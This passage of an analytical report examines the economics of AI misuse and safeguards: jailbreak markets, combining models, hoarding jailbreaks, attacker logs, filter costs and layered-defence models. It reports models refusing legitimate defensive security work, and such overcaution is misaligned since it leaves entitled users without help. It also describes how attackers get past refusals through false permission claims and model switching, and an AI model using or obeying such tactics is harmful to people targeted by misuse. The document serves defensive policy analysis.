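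Sellers also offer jailbreaks themselves, though not for every model. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) reports that one Telegram seller claimed in June to have jailbreaks for nearly all major models. ZeroFox found no Telegram offers for Claude Fable 5. This is consistent with FAR.AI's results, but sellers had very little time because the US government brought about a shutdown of access to the model within days of its launch.

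### Using several models for one task

The net-gain formula assumes an attacker uses only one model, but an attacker can also combine models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested this on 300 requests for code containing a deliberate security flaw, pairing a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that usually complies.

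Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded, because it refused. Llama 2 70B alone succeeded on at most 3 percent of requests, mostly because it lacked the ability. Together they succeeded on 43 percent. Claude's safeguards never failed, since it produced nothing harmful.

The weaker model still has to be capable enough for the combination to work. With Llama 2 13B instead of 70B, the success rate with Claude 3 Opus was only 4 percent. Mistral 7B succeeded 24 percent of the time on its own and 50 percent with Claude. GPT-4 graded the answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a jump from 3 to 43 percent is too large for grading errors to explain.

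*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) covers newer models and questions about biology. Its results show how much an open-weight model gained from a hosted partner:

| Open-weight model | Score alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| Qwen3 235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |

Llama gained the most, partly because it often refused when it worked alone. Qwen3, the best of the three on its own, gained nothing from GPT-5 and 12 points from Gemini. Combinations may therefore matter less as open-weight models improve, because the attacker will need less help. Jones and colleagues expected the danger to grow, since their success rates generally rose with the quality of both models. Both views can be right, because better models raise the combined score even though the hosted model's contribution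 to it can shrink.

The net-gain calculation treats a pair of models as another option, with its own value and costs. Those costs exclude breaking the stronger model, because the attacker doesn't have to break it. A high cost of breaking a model is therefore weaker evidence of safety when the attacker can divide the task up. Combinations also give attackers a separate reason to welcome variety because, unlike two copies of one model, two models with different strengths can together do what neither can do alone, even if nobody ever jailbreaks the stronger one.

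### Using a jailbreak now or saving it

An attacker who has found a good jailbreak may do better to save it for a more capable model, but the jailbreak could stop working in the meantime. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a 2026 essay, sets out a simple way to weigh the benefit of waiting against that risk.

Let *h* be the jailbreak's half-life, the number of months after which it has a 50 percent chance of still working. Let *t* be the number of months in which AI capability doubles. The value of using the jailbreak today is 1, and each doubling adds another 1. After a delay of *Δ* months, the expected value is

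*U = (1 + Δ ÷ t) × 2<sup>−Δ/h</sup>*

The first factor grows as models improve, and the second shrinks as the jailbreak ages. Setting the derivative to zero gives the point where one more month of waiting gains exactly as much as it loses:

*1 ÷ t = (ln 2 ÷ h) × (1 + Δ ÷ t)*

Solving for the delay gives

*Δ = h ÷ ln 2 − t*

or zero if the result is negative. For *t*, the essay uses 4.3 months, based on measurements by the research organisation METR of how long a task AI systems can complete. If *h* is 6 months, the best delay is 6 ÷ 0.693 − 4.3, or about 4.4 months. By then the jailbreak is worth twice as much if it works, and it has a 60 percent chance of working, so its expected value is 1.22. Other half-lives give very different answers:

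| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Expected value, compared with use today |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | about a day | 1.00 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 1.22 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1.90 |
| 5 years | almost 7 years | 7.8 |

Unknown flaws in ordinary software survive for a median of roughly five years, according to the essay. Jailbreaks of hosted models probably don't last nearly that long. For example, all ten of FAR.AI's biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 failed on Grok 4.5.

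The formula overstates the benefit of waiting, partly because it assumes that using the jailbreak leads to its discovery, so the attacker can use it only once. A careful attacker might use it today and find that it still works later. With a half-life of six months, waiting raises the expected value only from 1 to 1.22, so using the jailbreak immediately is better if there is more than about an 18 percent chance that early use won't ruin it for later.

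Impatience has a similar effect. If an attacker values a gain half as much when it comes six months later, this works like a second half-life of six months. Together, the two make a half-life of three months, and the best delay falls from 4.4 months to a day. Criminals who need money soon may well be that impatient, but an intelligence service may not be.

The result also depends on how the value grows with capability. If the value doubled with every doubling of capability, instead of rising by a fixed amount, the attacker in the example would always gain by waiting longer. An attacker whose task needs no better model than today's gains nothing by waiting. The essay acknowledges that growth could be faster or slower than it assumes.

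A jailbreak's half-life depends on how quickly the provider learns of it and fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading companies with a definite route for reporting one. When Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the company behind Grok in October 2025, he received only an automated reply. A jailbreak may last a long time at such a company, but it isn't worth hoarding if a replacement costs $200. Fixes are probably faster at the companies where a replacement would be expensive. Few jailbreaks are therefore likely to be both durable and scarce, the combination that makes hoarding most worthwhile.

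According to the essay, some well-funded groups are reasonably likely to be stockpiling jailbreaks, though it gives no direct evidence. If they are, current records of misuse understate what these groups could do, and an analyst would wrongly conclude from them that the groups had settled for weaker models.

### What offenders have done

The best record of which models attackers actually choose comes from prompt logs and working files that they accidentally left exposed online. Researchers at Cisco's security group Talos collected these files and published an analysis, *Keep going bro, you've got this*, in August 2026. It reports that most of the attackers got models to comply by using nothing more sophisticated than a false claim that they had permission. Few of them therefore had any reason to look for another model.

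Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that most of the attackers in the logs Talos found used closed models. The net-gain formula predicts this when the price to break a hosted model is close to zero, because the attacker then takes the most capable or convenient one. But the logs came from computers running tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately with other software may leave nothing for Talos to find, so the logs can't show what share of attackers prefer closed models.

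In one clear case of displacement, a Spanish-speaking attacker wanted to find weaknesses in small apps that run inside Telegram. The first model refused, and the attacker spent a long time trying to persuade it before switching to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. The refusals only delayed the attacker, whose AI agent later copied a database with more than 1,300 users from one of the apps.

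Another attacker, who knew little about programming, was building a tool to knock websites offline and seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. The model supplied the basic tool and then began to object, but the attacker kept arguing with it instead of trying another. Changing models takes some knowledge and effort, and may be especially hard for a beginner who depends on one assistant for everything.

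Cisco Talos also found that an attacker's skill largely determines the results. Beginners got crude tools they couldn't repair or improve, while experts built effective systems for breaking into networks. The value of a model's help therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model. An expert gets more out of a leading model than a beginner does, so can justify spending more to break it.

Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian terrorist organisation Boko Haram, in 57 sessions. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises her 2026 report. The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, and said that both main factions had special units to operate them. Each unit had five to 20 people, according to ASIS International.

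The units paid for subscriptions on several platforms. When a model refused, trained members tried to get round the refusal or asked outside trainers for help, and when a provider blocked an account, they moved to another. Much of this is persistence rather than displacement to a less protected model. Their subscriptions would make displacement easy, but the published summary doesn't show which tool they turned to after a refusal.

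The organisation also spread its set-up cost much as a reseller does. Foreign jihadists trained selected commanders, who put questions to the models on behalf of fighters without access. DW reports that researchers saw supporters of extremist groups do something similar on a small scale, sharing prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. A terrorist group doesn't need to make a profit, so the value in the formula has to represent how much the group wants the result. Its members may also care very little about a ban or even prosecution.

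Juelich relies on her interviewees' recollections, and the training sessions they described took place between 2023 and 2025. She did not test whether their methods would work on the latest safeguards or measure how much AI improved the group's attacks.

### How much displacement there is

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* bases its case for displacement on what attackers are likely to do after a model refuses them. They will probably try several models until they find one that complies, settle for something less harmful, or attract the attention of security staff. FAR.AI did not follow any real attackers to test this argument.

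There are few observed cases. The Telegram attacker and the intruder in Mexico both switched models, but the user behind the campaign against Sanae Takaichi may have gone ahead without another model. Kriminal's reliance on Grok suggests that resellers look for weak safeguards, but nobody has shown that Kriminal's operators tried a stronger model first.

These cases show that displacement happens, but not how often, because a refused attacker who gives up leaves little to investigate, while one who switches models and succeeds may end up in a security company's report. A single provider can't measure the rate either, because it can't see what users do after they leave. There seems to be no published count of what refused attackers do next.

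An analyst has to assume what share of blocked attackers will switch models, and see how much the answer depends on it. If 60 percent of the attackers one provider stops switch to another model, and that model helps 80 percent of them, 48 percent of the misuse still happens. If only 20 percent switch, the figure is 16 percent. The higher rate seems more realistic for skilled attackers and for tasks that an open-weight model can already do, because the alternative may cost them only $20 a month. The lower rate may be more realistic for beginners, or for tasks that only the leading closed models can do.

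## Estimating what it costs to defend one model

A provider that tries to stop these attackers has five main costs. It pays for the computation that filters use, loses business when it refuses honest requests, employs people to build and test the safeguards, may have to check who its customers are, and sometimes releases a model late. Over a year, the total is

*filter overhead × computing bill + wrongful refusals × loss per refusal + staff and testing + customer checks + profit lost through delay*

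The first two items grow with the number of requests. Staff and testing cost much the same whether a model has a thousand users or a billion, so twenty providers that each develop their own safeguards together pay for that work twenty times.

### What filters cost to run

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually detailed figures for Anthropic's own filters. One filter inspects requests, and another inspects answers while the model writes them. Anthropic trained both on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, called a constitution. A Claude model refused 14 percent of a set of new jailbreak attempts without the filters and more than 95 percent with them. The filters added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

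Sharma and colleagues tested that version with automated attacks. Their better-known result, that people spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, came from an earlier prototype that refused far more legitimate requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak for the first generation of filters.

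Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, greatly reduced the computation the filters need, mainly by no longer running a computationally intensive one on every exchange. In the final design, a probe screens all traffic, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger filter. The probe is a simple formula that uses numbers the model has already calculated while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation.

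A short calculation reproduces most of the saving. If the larger filter costs 1 unit per exchange, an intermediate design whose first filter cost about a third as much and passed on 10 percent of traffic cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The probe passes on 5.5 percent of traffic, which lowers the cost to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the intermediate design's cost.

| Design | Computation, relative to the older filters | Serious attacks found per million test queries | Ordinary requests refused |
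|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads request and answer together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then larger filter | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger filter | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

If the older filters added 23.7 percent to the cost of running a model, 3.5 percent of that is 0.8 percent of the running cost, which fits Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1 percent for Claude Opus 4. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the figure close to 5 percent for some models. The difference may arise because the same filter makes up a larger share of the cost when the model is small. For a provider with good engineers, 1 to 5 percent is a reasonable range.

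How much refusals fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports a drop of 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent of requests. Compared with the older filters in the table, the drop is only about a third, and both intermediate designs refused slightly fewer requests than the final one.

The evidence that the new system is harder to break is weaker than the evidence that it is cheaper. An attack counted as serious if it drew out answers to at least six of eight questions about weapons of mass destruction, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries against the older filters and one in 198,000 against the new system. At the old rate, they would have found an average of 3.7 attacks in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12 percent of the time, so luck could explain the difference. Experts outside the bounty programme also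 found universal jailbreaks for the design with two filters, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

The tester who found the one serious attack on the new system took 30 hours, and all the testers together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. At $200 an hour, the attack cost $6,000 counting only the successful tester's time, or about $347,000 counting everyone's. The lower figure is closer to the cost for an exceptionally good attacker, and the higher figure is closer to the average cost for the whole group.

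### Refusals that hinder defenders

A refusal rate of 0.05 percent sounds negligible, but it is an average over all users, and some people's honest work looks very much like an attack. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 requests from a competition in which American students defend live computer networks against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 percent of these requests, although every one was legitimate. The rate was 19.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 6.6 percent for the open-weight Llama 3.3. (Campbell and colleagues counted vague, evasive answers as refusals.)

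The models refused 43.8 percent of requests for help hardening a system (closing its weaknesses before somebody exploits them) and 34.3 percent of requests to analyse malicious software. They never refused to help read logs.

The models refused students more often when the students explained that they had permission, rejecting 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6 percent of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues removed the explanations, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. Yet false claims of permission worked for most of the attackers in the Cisco Talos logs. The models and dates differ, but in both cases the user's word was the only evidence of permission.

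Newer models still cause the same problem. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff tried to use leading hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agent, but the models blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. Staff instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The company advised other defenders to have a capable model they can run themselves ready before an attack, but said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

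In *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that few organisations could have switched so quickly. He calls the time that defenders lose to refusals a safety penalty, and he is right that a refusal can harm a defender more than an attacker, since an attacker can usually choose when to start. But he goes too far in saying that attackers avoid the penalty entirely because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse. The attackers in his own organisation's logs mostly used closed models and sometimes lost time to refusals.

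Providers can reduce the loss by giving a weaker answer instead of none. When a request to Claude Fable 5 touches certain sensitive topics, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, including some harmless ones. The effect varies greatly by subject. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science from 93.18 to 55.56 percent. They made little difference on a test of longer tasks for AI agents, where Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled itself and 22.0 percent overall.

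The provider bears only part of the cost of refusing legitimate requests. If refusals delay a hospital's security team by an hour during an attack, the provider may lose a customer, but the hospital bears most of the damage. An analyst should therefore keep two totals, one for the provider and one for society.

### Staff, customer checks and delays

Building good safeguards takes scarce specialists. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. The cost includes both their salaries and the work they stopped doing on those teams.

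Outside testing can be cheap by comparison. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack their prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Their best estimate is that participants spent 4,720 hours, which would cost $944,000 at $200 an hour. With a bounty, the provider pays for results, so much of the time testers spend on failed attempts is unpaid.

Identity checks can reduce the harm from refusals, because a provider that knows who a customer is doesn't have to rely on what the customer claims in a chat. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has kept its Mythos model from the public and supplied it to organisations for cyber defence. Identity checks require staff to examine applications, and some honest customers will go elsewhere rather than wait or hand over documents. An analyst can estimate the cost of the checks by multiplying the number of applicants by the staff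 cost per application, then adding the profit lost from customers who give up.

Delaying a release may cost more than any of these. According to TechSpot, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of what the company called "critical" cybersecurity capabilities. A provider can sometimes shorten a delay by accepting more refusals. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter so that customers could use the model while researchers worked on a more precise filter. Releasing early is also risky. The US export controls that led to Fable 5's shutdown followed reports that researchers had jailbroken it within days.

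To see how these costs compare, suppose a provider spends $500 million a year on computing, answers 20 billion requests and loses 50 cents for each wrongful refusal. One month's delay costs it $40 million in profit. The overheads and refusal rates below are Anthropic's, and the other numbers are only illustrations:

| | With the 2025 filters | With the 2026 filters |
|---|---|---|
| Filter computation (23.7% or 1%) | $118.5 million | $5 million |
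| Wrongful refusals (0.38% or 0.05%) | $38 million | $5 million |
| Staff and testing | $25 million | $25 million |
| Customer checks | $5 million | $5 million |
| One month's delay | $40 million | $40 million |
| **Total** | **$226.5 million** | **$80 million** |

Computation makes up more than half of the first total but only 6 percent of the second, half of which comes from the delay. Counting only the cost of running filters would now miss most of the total. How much a provider should spend also depends on how much harm the spending prevents and who would otherwise suffer it.

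### What another layer is worth

Nearly everyone recommends layered defence but nobody says what a layer is worth, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A simple model gives an answer. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, wrote about attacks on computer networks, but his reasoning also applies to AI safeguards. Suppose there are *k* layers, each fails against an attempt with chance *f*, and attackers make *A* attempts. One attempt gets past every layer with chance *f<sup>k</sup>*, so the chance of at least one breach is

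*1 − (1 − f<sup>k</sup>)<sup>A</sup>*

If three layers each fail 10 percent of the time, a single attempt succeeds 0.1 percent of the time. After 1,000 attempts, the chance of a breach is 63 percent. A fourth layer reduces that chance to 9.5 percent, and six layers reduce it to 0.1 percent.

If an attacker makes *A* attempts against *k* layers, and each layer lets through a fraction *f* of the attempts that reach it, the chance of a breach is roughly *A·f<sup>k</sup>* when that chance is small. One more layer therefore offsets *1 ÷ f* times as many attempts. If *f* is 10 percent, six extra layers offset a millionfold increase.

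Weak layers are a much less efficient defence. In Lohn's example, ten layers that each fail 43 percent of the time keep the chance of a breach at 0.1 percent against five attempts. Keeping it there against five million attempts would take about 17 more layers. If each of the 27 layers wrongly refused 1 percent of honest requests, independently of the others, the system would refuse 24 percent of them.

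The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, which was rarely true of automated attacks in the past. If a network's defences stop one copy of a computer worm, they usually stop a million copies. Similarly, a thousand people who paste the same published jailbreak into a chatbot count as roughly one attempt. Lohn worries that AI could make each attempt original.

Not every filter counts as a separate layer. In Anthropic's new system, the larger filter checks only requests that the probe flags, so an attack that gets past the probe never reaches the larger filter. If two filters each miss 10 percent of attacks, independently, and either can block a request alone, together they miss 1 percent. If the second checks only what the first flags, they miss 10 percent plus a tenth of the remaining 90 percent, or 19 percent in all. Providers avoid most of this loss by making the first filter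 very sensitive, but the arrangement mainly saves money, so an analyst should count it as one layer.

### When attackers learn from their failures

A patient attacker doesn't have to beat all the layers at once. Lohn also considers attackers who work out how to get past one layer, keep using that method and move on to the next. On average, such an attacker fails *(1 − f) ÷ f* times before breaking each layer, so the total number of failures is

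*k × (1 − f) ÷ f*

With three layers and an *f* of 10 percent, an attacker who learns from each attempt fails 27 times on average, compared with 999 times for one who learns nothing. For the attacker who learns, another layer adds nine failures instead of making the task ten times as long. That attacker will eventually get through every layer, so the defence works only if the provider notices the attack before then.

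Let *d* be the chance of detection at each failed attempt, and let *B* be the number of attackers. Lohn assumes that the provider removes an attacker it detects and repairs whatever the attacker had broken. He puts the chance that at least one attacker gets through at

*1 − (1 − (1 − d)<sup>k(1−f)/f</sup>)<sup>B</sup>*

Lohn's example has 15 layers that take an average of 20 attempts each to break, so *f* is 5 percent. Each attempt also has a 5 percent chance of being detected. An average attacker fails 15 × 19 = 285 times, and the chance of staying undetected throughout is 0.95<sup>285</sup>, or about one in 2.2 million. With 100,000 attackers, the chance of a breach is 4.4 percent, so Lohn concludes that it is under 5 percent.

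This calculation is too optimistic, because it treats every attacker as having average luck. Some will break a layer on the first or second try, and among 100,000 attackers the lucky ones matter most. Under Lohn's own assumptions, the chance of breaking one layer before detection is

*f ÷ (1 − (1 − f)(1 − d))*

which is 0.05 ÷ 0.0975, or about 51 percent. Each layer therefore stops about half of the attackers who reach it. Halving 100,000 fifteen times leaves about three, and the more exact figure is 4.5. The chance that at least one gets through is about 99 percent. Lohn's result would hold if every layer took exactly 20 attempts.

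His broader conclusion still holds after the correction, since 22 layers instead of 15 would bring the chance of a breach back below 5 percent. Improving detection by doubling *d* to 10 percent also works, reducing the chance with 15 layers from 99 to about 1 percent.

Few AI services are likely to have close to 15 separate layers. With three layers of this quality and 5 percent detection, about 13 percent of attackers would get through. If detection rose to 50 percent, fewer than one in 1,000 would. For a provider with only a few layers, better monitoring can therefore stop more attackers than another filter. When someone runs an open-weight model privately, *d* is zero, so an attacker will eventually break every layer that can be broken.

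A banned user may also return under another name. Lohn counts each return as a new attacker who starts from the beginning. This is a reasonable assumption if the provider has found and fixed the weaknesses, but a user who still has a working jailbreak needs only a new account. Identity checks make that account harder to get.

### Whether layers fail independently

All these calculations assume that getting past one layer makes the next no easier to pass. Layers that learned from the same examples may well share blind spots. If *r* now measures the overlap between layers instead of models, an attempt gets past all of them with chance

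*r·f + (1 − r)·f<sup>k</sup>*

With three layers and an *f* of 10 percent, the share that gets through is 0.1 percent when *r* is zero, 1.1 percent when *r* is 0.1 and 3.1 percent when *r* is 0.3. Extra layers can never bring it below *r·f*, so at an *r* of 0.1 even a hundred layers would let through 1 percent.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested how seven real safeguards combine. It attacked Vicuna, a small open-weight model that is easy to jailbreak, when protected by each safeguard alone and then by all seven together. Without safeguards, the main automated attack succeeded on 74 percent of 100 harmful requests. A separate language model that checks requests and answers reduced this to 3 percent. Another safeguard reduced it to 65 percent, and the other five made no measurable difference.

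The strong filter accounted for nearly all the blocking, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the other six safeguards without it. Multiplying the six separate success rates gives an estimate that 14 percent of attacks will get through, but 57 percent did. The estimate is too low mainly because most of these safeguards blocked almost nothing. Their success rates all measured how often Vicuna itself complied, so multiplying them counts Vicuna's own resistance six times. An analyst should instead measure what share of otherwise successful attacks each safeguard stops.

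A more careful prediction, the share of requests on which all six safeguards had failed separately, was also too low. It was 47 percent, 10 points below the result for the safeguards combined.

It was harder to tell whether the safeguards shared weaknesses. Even with no safeguard, the results of two separate runs of the attack had a correlation of 0.62, largely because some harmful requests are much easier to get answered than others. For pairs of the six weaker safeguards, the correlation was between 0.49 and 0.65. The safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, but there is no sign in these results that their designs were the reason.

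The strength of a layer also depends on the attack. When a language model rewrote the prompts, the strong filter let through 19 percent of attacks instead of 3 percent. A provider that measures *f* using one attack method may badly misjudge its value for an attacker who uses another.

Of 100 harmless requests, each of the seven safeguards left between 8 and 39 unanswered when used alone, and 60 went unanswered under at least one of them. With all seven combined, 83 went unanswered, including 23 that every safeguard had let through alone. Combining them has this effect because some of the safeguards change the request or the model's instructions, which affects how the rest of the system responds. Anthropic's figure of 0.05 percent shows that careful engineering can avoid refusals on this scale, but a provider can't predict a layered system's refusal rate by testing each safeguard separately.

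Different kinds of detector seem to be more independent than similar ones, even when trained on similar data. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe agreed less with a separate filter than two filters agreed with each other. Pairing the probe with a filter also stopped more attacks than pairing two filters, and cost less. Timm and colleagues also recommend using independent filters for inputs and outputs, and monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals.

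### Three filters on one model, or one filter at each of three providers

Suppose one model has three independent filters that each miss 10 percent of attacks. An attack has to get past all three, so its chance of success is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent.

Suppose that three providers with equally capable models each have one of these filters. An attacker who needs only one model succeeds if any filter fails. The chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 percent, so the chance that at least one fails is 27.1 percent. That is 271 times the 0.1 percent chance of getting past all three filters when they protect a single model.

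The gap remains wide when an attacker can try repeatedly. An attacker who makes 30 independent attempts against the model with three filters has about a 3 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Making ten attempts at each of the three providers instead raises that chance to 96 percent.

If all three providers install all three filters, an attacker who tries each provider once has a 0.3 percent chance of getting through at least once, but the industry runs nine filters instead of three. If two providers install all three filters and the third keeps a single filter, the chance is 10.2 percent, nearly all of it from the third provider.

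Shared weaknesses affect the two arrangements in opposite ways. If all three filters miss exactly the same attacks, an attack's chance of getting past all three on one model rises from 0.1 to 10 percent. With one filter at each provider, the chance that at least one fails drops from 27 to 10 percent, because an attack that fails at the first provider will also fail at the other two.

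## Finding out who will pay for defence

A provider with one filter will add two more only if the provider finds them worth the money, but most of the people the extra filters would protect may never have been its customers. To predict how well defended the models will be, an analyst has to compare the provider's losses from misuse with everyone else's.

### What a company should spend for its own sake

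Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. Let *v* be the chance of a breach if the company spends nothing more, *L* the loss from a breach, and *S(z)* the chance that remains after the company spends *z*. Its net gain is

*(v − S(z)) × L − z*

The company should keep spending until another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. Since the first dollars prevent the most loss, it reaches that point fairly early. For two broad families of *S(z)*, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend is never more than 1/*e* (about 37 percent) of the expected loss *v × L*.

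A simple case shows where this number comes from. Suppose every extra dollar removes the same share of whatever risk is left, so that *S(z) = v × e<sup>−cz</sup>*, where *c* measures how well the money works. The best spending, as a share of the expected loss, is then

*ln(y) ÷ y, where y = c × v × L*

This share peaks at 1/*e*, when *y* equals *e*. It is lower when the safeguards work less well, because they are then poor value, and when they work better, because the company needs less of them.

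Suppose the chance of a breach is 10 percent, and a breach would cost the company $50 million but cost society as a whole $1 billion. In the last two rows, *c* has the value at which the company's best spending just reaches its ceiling:

| | Counting the company's loss | Counting society's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a breach | $50 million | $1 billion |
| Expected loss | $5 million | $100 million |
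| Ceiling on spending (37%) | $1.84 million | $36.8 million |
| Best spending in the simple case | $1.84 million | $7.35 million |
| Chance of a breach that remains | 3.7% | 0.18% |

The best amount to spend can be well below the ceiling. Society's ceiling is 20 times the company's, but its best spending is only four times as high, because $7.35 million already removes nearly all the risk. The company stops at $1.84 million, which leaves society with an expected loss of $36.8 million. Spending another $5.5 million would reduce that loss by about $35 million, but the company would get back less than it spent. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, describes an extension that counts harm to outsiders along with the company's own loss.

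Gordon and Loeb assumed that the company cares only about average gains and losses, makes a single decision, and can affect whether attacks succeed but not how many there are. They excluded catastrophic losses, so their rule can't be used to calculate what protection against a biological weapon is worth.

Even under their assumptions, the 37 percent limit doesn't hold for every *S(z)*. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives cases where the best amount to spend is close to 50 percent of the expected loss, or close to 100 percent if one technical condition is relaxed. Suppose a repair costs $4.9 million and eliminates the entire expected loss of $5 million, while half the repair eliminates only half the loss. The company comes out $100,000 ahead by paying for the full repair, even though the repair costs 98 percent of the expected loss. Nobody has measured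 *S(z)* for AI safeguards, so an analyst should treat 37 percent as a rule of thumb.

Fixed costs matter more for AI providers than for the company in Gordon and Loeb's model, which is assumed to have some security staff already and is only deciding how much to add. In the example, spending $1.84 million brings the company a net gain of about $1.3 million. If setting up a safeguards team cost more than that gain, the company would do better to spend nothing. Society would still gain about $91 million from the larger programme, before the cost of the team. Small providers are therefore the most likely to go without safeguards, because they have less to lose and face much the same set-up cost.

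A provider may also spend less on defending a very weak model than a moderately weak one. In Gordon and Loeb's second family of functions, highly vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. In one of their examples, with $400,000 at stake, security is worth buying only if the chance of a successful attack is between about 10 and 70 percent. A provider whose model falls to almost any jailbreak may be above that range, because its first modest improvements would stop almost no one.

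### How separate efforts combine

Each provider's decision also depends on what the others do, since a provider may benefit from the others' spending without adding to it, which economists call free riding. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways separate efforts can combine into shared protection, and in 2004 Varian applied them to computer systems.

In the total-effort case, protection depends on everyone's combined effort. Many-target attacks come fairly close to this, because the attacker has to do new work for each system with different defences. In the weakest-link case, protection depends on whoever does least, as with a sea wall that several landowners build in sections. In the best-shot case, it depends on whoever does most. Safeguards research can work like this, since one published design for a good filter may serve the whole industry.

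Suppose three providers care only about the shared result. If each were alone, the first would spend $10 million on it, the second $8 million and the third $2 million.

| How efforts combine | What the three providers spend | Resulting protection |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | $10 million, nothing, nothing | $10 million |
| Best shot | $10 million, nothing, nothing | $10 million |
| Weakest link | $2 million each | $2 million |

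In the first two cases, the most interested provider pays for all the defence and the others free-ride. In the third, no provider gains by spending more than the least interested one, so they all spend the same amount as it does. They could spend even less if each expects the others to do so. All three results fall short of what would be best for the group, because no provider considers the benefit to the other two.

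Adding providers at random makes it more likely that at least one is very keen on defence, which helps when security depends on total effort or the best shot. But when security depends on the weakest link, adding providers hurts, because the group is more likely to include one that hardly cares.

The leading AI companies do more than the weakest-link row predicts, so they must have their own reasons to spend. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, studied a "weakest-target" game that is closer to the companies' position. The attacker strikes only the least protected player, so each player wants to be slightly better protected than the worst. For almost all the values in the study, the players together spent more than was best for the group, because part of their spending only determined who would be the victim.

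AI providers face this kind of contest over blame. If a company turns an attacker away and the attacker then succeeds with a competitor's model, the company avoids the bad publicity and lawsuits, but the crime still harms the public.

### When better safeguards on the best model prevent nothing

In any-one misuse, safety depends on the least protected model that can do the job. Suppose three equally capable models cost $15,000, $15,000 and $200 to break. If the first developer raises its model's cost to $150,000, the attacker can still break the third for $200. If the third developer raises its model's cost to $2,000, the attacker must spend ten times as much to start.

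Displacement can therefore lead companies to spend too much on defence, whereas the usual worry is that they spend too little. The company in the earlier example would lose $50 million from a misuse that costs society $1 billion. Blocking the attacker saves the company $50 million whatever the attacker does next, but it saves society the $1 billion only if the attacker doesn't succeed elsewhere.

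If half the blocked misuse happens anyway through other models, the best spending for society falls from $7.35 million to $6.1 million, which is still far more than the company's $1.84 million. If 95 percent happens anyway, the two amounts are equal, because 5 percent of $1 billion is $50 million. If 99 percent happens anyway, the best amount for society is zero, and the company's $1.84 million buys little except a better reputation. The company is therefore more likely to spend too little than too much, unless nearly all the blocked misuse happens anyway.

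Substitution between models can be nearly complete for tasks that a free open-weight model does well. For harder tasks, only one or two models may be adequate, and then the safeguards on the best model are the weakest link. An analyst should therefore look for the weakest link in each task, not once for the whole market.

Safeguards on a leading model can also be worth their cost when they work only temporarily. Suppose a new capability would cause $10 million of harm a month, safeguards prevent 80 percent of it, and an open-weight model catches up after six months. The safeguards prevent $48 million of harm in those six months, even if they prevent none afterwards.

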